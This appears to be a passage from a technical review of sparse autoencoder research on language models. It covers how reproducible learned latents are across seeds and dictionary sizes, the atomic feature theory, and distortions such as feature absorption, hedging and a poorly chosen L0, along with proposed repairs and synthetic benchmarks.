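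Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs the latents of the two dictionaries one-to-one and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the directions that latents detect and once on the directions they write. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions scaled to length 1) of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents passed, and 30% did for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

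A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a match this close is very unlikely to be chance. But two latents can meet the threshold and still differ quite a lot, which makes the test fairly lenient.

With seven more seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had a clear meaning, even though most runs would not learn them. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in another run had a vague description about single characters inside longer words.

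Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed, so agreement between those dictionaries may come partly from their shared starting point.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which latents reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, and compared latents only by the directions they write. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents were near one extreme, with 52% reappearing in at least 95% of runs and 10% in at most 5%.

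The unstable latents matter much less to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

The type of autoencoder also makes a difference, as these results from Gerasimov and colleagues show.

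| Type | L0 | Explained variance | In at most 5% of runs | In at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The ReLU dictionary is the most stable, but that doesn't make it the true one. Stability is necessary for the claim that latents are the model's true units, but it isn't sufficient. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, and few people think those directions are a model's features. Stability does seem to reflect something the model has learned, though. In a repeat of the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group collapsed, while automated descriptions could still score well.

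### Bad training or no right answer?

Disagreement between seeds could mean that there is one best dictionary but training misses it, in which case premise 4 fails, or that several dictionaries are equally good, in which case premise 3 fails. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of the same kind of data will converge if both premises hold, along with two routine assumptions about the data and the objective.

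Different training runs find different dictionaries partly because they use too little data. In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activation vectors nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their latents closely matched the larger run's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Reconstruction therefore nearly stops improving long before the dictionary settles. But more data doesn't seem to solve the whole problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

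They also found a sign that some of the remainder has no single correct set of directions. Unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller part of the space than stable ones, and this part was much the same in every run, so the runs had apparently divided the same region differently. In an artificial test, they put 20 of 100 features in a single plane. These reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost always. The uniqueness theorem predicts this, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The test shows that such crowding can cause instability, but the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

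A practical remedy for some purposes is to pool latents from many runs, keep those that reappear most often, and briefly train a new dictionary starting from them. When one team did this, the new dictionary reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary one and had many more stable latents.

### Larger dictionaries and split latents

Changing the seed doesn't change the dictionary's size, which researchers also have to choose. Feature splitting makes that choice difficult, because it isn't obvious whether base64 text, for example, should have one latent or three.

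Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 using a method they call stitching. They added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now included it twice, so they swapped the overlapping latents instead.

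Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half its size. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". So the smaller dictionary was incomplete, which is compatible with there being a true list of features, since a short dictionary has to leave some out.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries also resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if the larger dictionaries had combined concepts instead of separating them. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because activating one latent for a combination incurs a smaller penalty than activating one for each part.

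Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a 49,152-latent dictionary. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

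On average, the parts explained 55% of the variance in the original directions. By a rough estimate, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of an unrelated direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the latents clearly share components. But some of the remaining 45% could be specific to Einstein. A model might well have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction partly aligns with "scientist" and "Germany". The experiment shows that latents have internal structure, but not that the model lacks such a feature.

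Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

### The atomic theory

The strongest reply is from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026). In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that we should expect much of this instability if a true list of features exists and current dictionaries are too small to hold all of it.

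They start from a single postulate, an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis. With $M$ feature directions as the columns of $A$ and strengths $z(x)$, the model's representation of every input $x$ is

$$f(x)=A\,z(x)$$

At most $K$ strengths are nonzero on any input, and none is negative. The directions also need the safety margin mentioned earlier, which means there is a constant $\gamma>0$ such that $\lVert Av\rVert\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert$ for every list $v$ with up to $2K$ nonzero entries. The researchers call the features on this list atoms.

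Their uniqueness theorem differs from older ones because it also covers rivals of other sizes. Suppose the inputs are rich, meaning that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together with enough variety in their strengths. Take a rival dictionary with $m$ directions and at most $k$ active, with the same safety margin, that also reproduces every $f(x)$ exactly. Then:

- $k$ can't be less than $K$.
- If $m<M$, then $k\ge 2K$.
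- If $m=M$ and $k=K$, the rival is the atomic dictionary in a different order.

In other words, leaving out even one direction means that some inputs need at least twice as many active directions.

Peng and colleagues explain the pressure towards atoms by comparing a dictionary with a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day might invent one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

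This theorem is about complete dictionaries, which nobody has. Their recovery principle covers smaller ones. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. If a dictionary of size $m$ has an error within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom for which

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the dictionary recovers a longer and longer list that starts with the most common atoms. The proof assumes that no atom always appears together with another, and that $k$ is equal to the true $K$.

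Another theorem allows for hierarchies, in which a narrow "child" feature such as "jazz" is active only when its broad "parent", such as "music", is active too. Splitting would then be a temporary stage as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary has one latent for the whole family, a medium one has room only for latents that each mix a child with its parent, and a large enough one should have separate latents for the parent and each child.

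### Three predictions

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different sets of texts will share the atoms common in both sets, and that parent latents lost to splitting will return. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

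The results largely supported the first prediction. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Comparing when latents fire, instead of their directions, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Larger dictionaries also kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added narrow ones. With an ordinary clustering method, by contrast, all the clusters shrank as their number grew.

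To test agreement across training texts, the team trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched for each pair of collections. For principal components, the share was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Some pairs share datasets, which must increase the number of matches, but others have none in common. The comparison with principal components shows that not every method finds the same directions in data this similar. Principal components are still a weak baseline, because they depend heavily on which texts are most common.

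The third prediction has the most striking example, though its interpretation is the least certain. The researchers looked for a latent that fires on all words beginning with "a". For each of four longer prefixes, this table shows the share of words on which the best such latent fired in three Gemini dictionaries, and the number of latents that could be active.

| Latents | Active latents ($k$) | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
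|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The broad latent seems to break up and then return, which fits the theory. But $k$ also went up from 32 to 128 between the second row and the third. When Peng and colleagues used 128 for the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, so this example can't show that size alone brings the broad latent back. Still, across their tests with prefixes, places and species, dictionaries of the two largest sizes were best at recovering both broad and narrow categories.

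### How much the theory assumes

Because the postulate is an equation with no error term, circles and other curved features can satisfy it only if many atoms divide them up, and then it is hard to see why one division should be the true one. Peng and colleagues reply that patterns in which atoms are active together can produce curved shapes without any special geometry, and they show small groups of latents that trace out dates and colours. These examples show that atoms could produce such curves, but they do not rule out that the model uses the curve itself.

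Richness is an even stronger assumption. Taken literally, it requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, at infinitely many combinations of strengths. In the example of coloured shapes, suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, always at strength 1. The intended dictionary has six directions and uses two per input. A rival dictionary with nine directions, one for each coloured shape, is also exact and uses only one per input. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the inputs aren't rich, since two colours never occur together and the strengths never vary. If colour and shape varied in strength independently, one direction for "red square" could no longer fit every red square. Whether atoms are unique therefore depends on how freely a model's features combine, which nobody has measured.

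Even with hierarchies, which the theory allows, the directions are no longer unique. If feature $j$ is active only when its parent $i$ is, then for any $\lambda\ge0$

$$z_i a_i+z_j a_j=(z_i+\lambda z_j)\,a_i+z_j\,(a_j-\lambda a_i)$$

Both sides of the formula have the same number of active entries, and the entries are active on the same inputs. The data therefore determine when the child feature is active but not its direction. This ambiguity is harmless for detecting "jazz" but matters more for steering a model with the "jazz" direction, since the formula allows many possible directions. Such hierarchies are common among concepts in language.

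The recovery principle also guarantees much less than the experiments found. If the frequency of atoms falls off as $1/i^2$, where $i$ is an atom's rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only like $\sqrt m$ for a dictionary of $m$ latents. For 4,096 latents that is 64, times an unknown constant, whereas about 2,900 persisted in the experiments. If frequency falls off as $1/i$, as it roughly does for words, the combined frequency of the atoms left out of the dictionary is about $\ln(M/m)$ times that of the most common atom, where $M$ is the total number of atoms. The theorem may then guarantee nothing until the dictionary is almost complete. Peng and colleagues think their bound is too pessimistic, and dictionaries in their simulations recovered far more atoms than it guarantees. Still, the high persistence in real dictionaries is encouraging evidence for the theory but doesn't strictly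 follow from the theorem.

Embedding models are a favourable place to look for atoms because their output summarises a whole text and is built so that simple comparisons between vectors reflect similarity of meaning. A language model's residual stream also has to carry whatever later layers need to compute the next token. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step.

### Where the evidence still conflicts

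The results on instability and persistence are mostly about different latents, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini dictionaries with a new seed and found the same decline that Paulo and Belrose had reported.

| Latents | Matched with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
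| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As dictionaries grow, the share of latents that reappear in a run with another seed falls, but the number that reappear rises. Paulo and Belrose stressed the falling share and concluded that autoencoders diverge with scale. The atomic theory is about the rising number. Both descriptions are correct, and they are consistent with each dictionary having a reproducible core and a tail that varies from run to run.

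Frequency explains much of which latents belong to the core. In the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. The GPT-2 results are consistent with this. In the Pythia dictionaries, every run shared the most frequent latents, but a significant number of orphans also fired more often than typical shared latents. The atomic theory would need an explanation other than frequency for those orphans.

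The choice of sparsity is a more serious problem. According to the theory, $k$ should match a fixed property of the model, and setting it too low produces mixed latents. Yet raising $k$ at a fixed dictionary size made latents *less* stable in GPT-2 and Pythia. It also lowered persistence in five of the six embedding dictionaries where Peng and colleagues tried it. They take this as support for the usual practice of increasing $k$ along with dictionary size. That may be good advice, but their recovery theorem uses the same $K$ at every size, and nobody has an independent way to measure $K$.

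Once we account for frequency and sparsity, the remaining disagreement is about why rare latents are unstable. On the atomic theory, the dictionary is too small, and larger dictionaries with more data and a suitable $k$ should make them stable. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right that some unstable latents are arbitrary divisions of a shared region, those latents will stay unstable at any dictionary size. The experiments so far can't distinguish these explanations, because the largest embedding dictionary that anyone has retrained with a new seed has 32,768 latents, and nearly half of them changed. Peng and colleagues use a dictionary with 131,072 latents as a stand-in for the true atoms, but it has no second run for comparison.

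Premise 3 therefore has reasonable support for common features and little for rare ones. A researcher who finds a latent for French text can expect to find it again in another run. A latent for something that appears once in a million tokens could be a real feature of the model or an artifact of the random seed, and the simplest first check is to train a second autoencoder with a different seed.

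## How the sparsity penalty distorts what is learned

A latent can reappear with every random seed and still be wrong, because every run minimises the same loss. Even if a true dictionary exists, a false one may have a lower loss. In that case, training will not recover the model's features, and premise 4 fails.

### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Suppose a general "parent" feature, such as a word starting with S, occurs alone on 20% of tokens and together with a specific "child" feature, such as the word "short", on 5%. The child never occurs without the parent. Both features have strength 1, and their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular.

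The true dictionary uses one latent on 20% of tokens and two on 5%, for an average of $0.20+2\times0.05=0.30$. If the child's latent instead writes $f_1+f_2$ and the parent's latent detects $f_1-f_2$, the parent's latent stays off whenever the child is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but no token needs more than one latent, so the average falls to 0.25. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. The parent's latent now misses a fifth of the tokens where the parent feature is present, and this can't be detected from the reconstruction error or the L0.

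An L1 penalty favours the same solution. If dictionary directions have length 1, the child's latent must fire at $\sqrt2$ to write $f_1+f_2$, so the average sum of activations falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. This reduction is smaller, but the reconstruction gets no worse.

Absorption depends on the same ambiguity between parents and children that is a problem for the atomic theory. Once the child's latent writes $f_1+f_2$, the parent's latent only needs to supply the difference between the two features' strengths. If the strengths are equal, the parent's latent doesn't fire. If they vary, it may just fire more weakly. In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's strength varied slightly, and its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent didn't fire.

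### The word "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, the team needed a feature whose correct value they knew for every token, so they chose the token's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts ending in phrases such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe to read the letter from the residual stream at the token "dog". Then they looked in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the latent most similar to the probe for each letter. None of the dictionaries identified first letters as well as the probes did.

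One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but it didn't fire on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. This second latent's direction had only about a fifth of the first's similarity to the probe's "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

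Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the dictionary had included in the "short" latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. It also stops at layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to a later token, and switching off latents at the original token has little effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, drops the switching-off step to cover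 later layers.

Absorption isn't limited to unusual features like spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent that fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". When they increased the dictionary from 300 latents to 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

The reconstruction still contains the parent feature in all these cases, so absorption does little harm to someone who uses the whole dictionary. It does much more harm to someone who relies on one latent as a detector. A latent for deception could look perfect on its strongest examples yet fail to activate on any kinds of deception that have their own latents.

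### Too few latents

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that using a smaller dictionary creates a different problem.

Keep the same parent and child, but allow only one latent. It ought to represent the parent and ignore the child, which gives a squared error of 1 on 5% of tokens, or 0.05 on average. Now tilt the latent towards the child by an angle $\theta$, using the same direction for detecting and writing. The average error becomes

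$$0.20\sin^2\theta+0.05\,(1-\sin2\theta)$$

This is lowest, at 0.038, at about 13 degrees. The best latent is therefore a mixture with about a quarter as much child as parent. The researchers also trained a latent on features with these frequencies and got the same result. They call the effect hedging, because the latent reconstructs both features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

Hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature, comes from the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty does not cause it, because the latent still fires on the same tokens after mixing. In the experiments, raising the penalty did not remove the mixture. Hedging needs only a correlation between features, not a strict hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other.

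To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now represented. The researchers measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was far worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even with 65,536 it didn't reach zero. In a separate test, they added a single latent, which fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

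Every current dictionary is probably too small in this sense, including the one for Claude 3 Sonnet that lacked latents for many London boroughs.

### Too few active latents

Mixing also occurs when a dictionary has enough latents but is allowed to use too few at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, made artificial data from 50 features, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 found all the features. One with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures of correlated features, and its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to the same L0.

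Better training would not help, because training was already minimizing the error as intended. The researchers prove that when L0 is below its true value, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, they started an autoencoder at the true dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8, and its latents drifted into mixtures. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but many latents stay correct, whereas setting it too low affects them all.

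This undermines the usual way of comparing autoencoders, by how well they reconstruct at a given L0. At an L0 of 5, that comparison would rank an autoencoder that learned the mixtures above one that learned the true features.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which the average similarity between dictionary directions is lowest. Their reasoning is that mixed latents have features in common, so their directions should be similar. On the artificial data, this method gave the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and latents were also best at classification tasks near that point. Many open dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

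The method is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. It requires training a series of autoencoders, and in one Gemma layer the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values. There may be no single best value, since some latents can fire too often while others fire too rarely at the same L0. The first-letter results also point to lower values. The cleanest letter latents appeared at an L0 of 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones, though the best setting varied by letter.

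### Latents that paraphrasing switches off

Raising L0 can also make rare latents less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. Among rare latents, which they define as active 0.5–5% of the time, 64.5% of activations survived a paraphrase at $k=32$, but only 49.7% did at $k=128$. Dictionary size changed this rate by about two percentage points. Reconstruction error in the largest dictionary fell by a third over the same range of $k$.

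The cause is the cutoff between the latents that TopK keeps and those it discards. As $k$ grows, the scores on either side of the cutoff get closer together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. One rare latent was the last of the 128 kept, but it fell to 155th after a paraphrase and was discarded. Of the activations closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared this way, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

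Some of these dropouts are legitimate, since a latent may detect a particular word that the paraphrase removes. But most users would expect a latent labeled something like "legal dispute" to stay active when the wording changes.

Huang and colleagues add a loss term to keep latents that are active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the survival rate from 46.7% to 55.5% with almost no loss in reconstruction. The gain was only 1.7 points in a small Qwen model, and there was none in Gemma 2 9B, where fewer texts had latents nearly tied at the cutoff.

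One study suggests that L0 is usually too low, and another finds that rare latents become less reliable as L0 rises. Both could be right, because a latent that mixes several related features can be triggered in more ways, so it might stay active when the text is paraphrased more often than a latent for a single feature. That reliability would be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence that the latent represents a true feature. Part of the problem may also be specific to methods in which latents compete for a fixed number of active places. JumpReLU avoids that competition, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that at high L0 it did much better than BatchTopK on classification.

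### Shrunken, dead and dense latents

The shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes is largely a solved problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests for it directly by keeping the same latents active on each input and refitting only their strengths. Refitting raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average in an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, but left the average unchanged in a TopK autoencoder. An earlier method, from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), also removed the shrinkage, by computing whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

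Dead latents are still common in some large dictionaries. A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so ordinary training can't revive it. Huang and colleagues found that only 51.5% of latents were alive in a 65,536-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 76.4% in one a quarter of the size. Dead latents also reduce a dictionary's effective size, which should make hedging worse.

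Dense latents, by contrast, fire on a large share of tokens. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many carry real signals, such as a token's position or part of speech, though they look like failures of the sparsity constraint. Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This makes sense for a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's activation can't go below zero and each sign needs its own latent. When the researchers removed the subspace these latents covered and trained a new autoencoder, few new dense latents appeared. The density therefore seems to come from the model, so stronger pressure towards sparsity would misrepresent the model.

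### Repairs and their price

Matryoshka autoencoders were designed to prevent absorption, and the parent and child example shows why they work. Suppose the parent's latent must also reconstruct the input by itself. If it doesn't fire when the child is present, it leaves a squared error of 2 on those tokens, or an average of 0.10 over all tokens. If it keeps firing, the average is 0.05. The loss therefore penalizes the gap in the parent's latent, and the child's latent can't compensate for it.

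In Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs used one latent on average to represent a first letter, instead of three. They explained 70% of the variance rather than 72% and took about 50% longer to train. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, absorption in SAEBench worsened as dictionaries grew, except in Matryoshka SAEs.

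But in the same example, if the parent's latent is used alone, the tilted version has a lower error (0.038) than the correct one (0.05). This is a drawback for Matryoshka autoencoders, because their early groups of latents are in effect small dictionaries and so they hedge.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso try to make the two faults cancel by adjusting the weight on the early reconstructions. Absorption subtracts some of the child from what the parent's latent detects, and hedging adds some. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, making each group's weight about three quarters of the next larger group's gave better results on several tests than either an ordinary autoencoder or a standard Matryoshka one. On one test of removing unwanted concepts, heavier weights did better, and the researchers couldn't explain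 why. They also show that one weight can't always cancel both faults for every feature.

A newer repair calculates the penalty across a whole batch. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, point out that L1 and TopK apply to each token separately, and that on a single token using one latent always appears sparser than using two. For each latent, their penalty takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations across the batch. It then adds the results for pairs of latents with similar directions.

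For 100 tokens of the parent-and-child example, the two ways of counting give opposite verdicts:

| Dictionary | Sum of activations (L1) | Sum of square roots across the batch |
|---|---|---|
| True | 30.0 | $\sqrt{25}+\sqrt5\approx7.2$ |
| Absorbed | 27.1 | $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{10}\approx7.6$ |

The full penalty favours the true dictionary even more, because its weight depends on how similar the two directions are, and here the true directions are perpendicular.

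In Gemma 2 2B, the new penalty reduced absorption without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka reduced absorption further but lost some reconstruction quality. The guarantee behind the new penalty depends on a condition that held for 88% of the absorption pairs the researchers checked. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar in the model. For example, the model's directions for Einstein and "scientist" might overlap, in which case penalizing similar latents would make the dictionary less accurate.

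### Bad engineering or the wrong target?

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that researchers who have given up on the method are overcorrecting. He co-wrote the studies of hedging and wrong L0, and admits that sparse autoencoders didn't help his own interpretability research. But he still considers them the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, and wants the field to "lock in on engineering". His suggestions include using earlier tokens to choose which latents fire, and continually adding latents while discarding those that don't work.

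The Matryoshka results support this view. Bussmann and colleagues note that people had thought absorption might be a fundamental barrier, yet a simple change to the loss removed most of it. They conclude that other faults may be easier to fix than they look. But they also call sparsity an imperfect proxy for interpretability, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues think absorption reveals a fundamental limitation of using sparsity to extract features.

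The false dictionary scores better than the true one, so an improved score doesn't show that the method has been fixed, as it would with an ordinary engineering fault. Repairing the method means changing the score, and researchers need some other reason to believe that the new score will be better for the true dictionary. Matryoshka assumes that general features should come first, and the batch penalty assumes that similar directions are usually redundant. Both assumptions work for first letters, where researchers know the right answer, but researchers don't know the right answer for most of what a language model represents.

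Garriga-Alonso also allows that the problem may go deeper than engineering. He suggests that sparse autoencoders might start working once someone finds a better account of how models represent concepts, which would replace the assumptions behind the loss. He says Lee Sharkey's group has already stopped working on sparse autoencoders for theoretical reasons of this kind and now tries to decompose a model's weights instead of its activation vectors.

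The case for fixing these distortions through engineering is strongest for shrinkage and absorption, where researchers have removed most of the fault with modest drawbacks. It is weaker for hedging, because as long as a dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, and those features are correlated, training to minimize squared error will favor latents that mix features. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but allows more absorption, so researchers would need a fix for absorption that doesn't rely on small dictionaries.

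## Can the usual scores tell true features from random ones?

A false dictionary can have a lower training loss than the true one, so support for premise 4 has to come from other evidence. Researchers usually rely on a few standard scores, which count as evidence only if a dictionary that matches the model's features clearly outscores one that doesn't. They have tested whether this holds by using artificial data with known features and by scoring autoencoders that should have learned little or nothing.

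### What the scores measure

Explained variance comes almost directly from the loss, so it adds little. *SAEBench* collects several other scores, of which researchers most often cite three.

In automated interpretability scoring, a language model uses a latent's description to predict which new passages activate the latent. If half of the passages do, random guessing scores 0.5.

Sparse probing starts with examples labelled for a concept, such as texts labelled by language. Researchers rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on the top latent or the top few. High accuracy means the dictionary has concentrated the concept in a few latents. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

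Causal editing tests whether latents can change one fact without changing others. In a test called RAVEL, researchers copy some of the latent activations for "Tokyo" onto the token "Paris", and train a mask to choose which ones to copy. After a perfect edit, the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5.

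### Planting the features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each vector was the sum of about 20 directions, mostly at strengths near 1. They gave their autoencoders 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the total number of directions and the approximate number in each vector.

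When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

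So a dictionary can be almost entirely wrong and still have a respectable explained variance. It is less clear how often this happens in language models, because the features in the test are packed very tightly. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so with 20 features active, the reading of an inactive feature is off by about $\sqrt{20}\times0.1\approx0.45$. By a rough estimate, about 40 inactive features will then have readings above 1, the strength of a typical active feature. Even an encoder that took dot products with the true directions would often pick the wrong features. TopK's success is therefore surprising, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

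Counting features makes the results look worse than counting activations does. The planted frequencies ranged from about one vector in 16 to one in 316,000, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The autoencoders in this test had a latent for every feature, so a defender can't explain the failures by arguing that a dictionary of limited size ought to favour common features, as the recovery principle of the atomic theory predicts. The failures must come from either training or the encoder, except perhaps for the rarest features, which may have appeared too seldom for any method to learn them.

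### A roomier test

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made artificial data that is larger and more like a language model's. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to parent-and-child hierarchies. The features also overlap much less. The average overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, compared with roughly 0.37 in the data of Korznikov and colleagues.

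The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models are probably too small as well. The researchers scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature, using a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88 out of 1. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout could recover nearly all the information that the autoencoders missed.

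Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders' design and training. Every feature in this data is a direction, and the autoencoders still fall short, so their failure here can't be blamed on features that aren't directions, as the failures of sparse autoencoders often are. The result doesn't show that every feature in a real model is a direction, but it does show that premise 4 can fail even when premises 1 and 2 hold.

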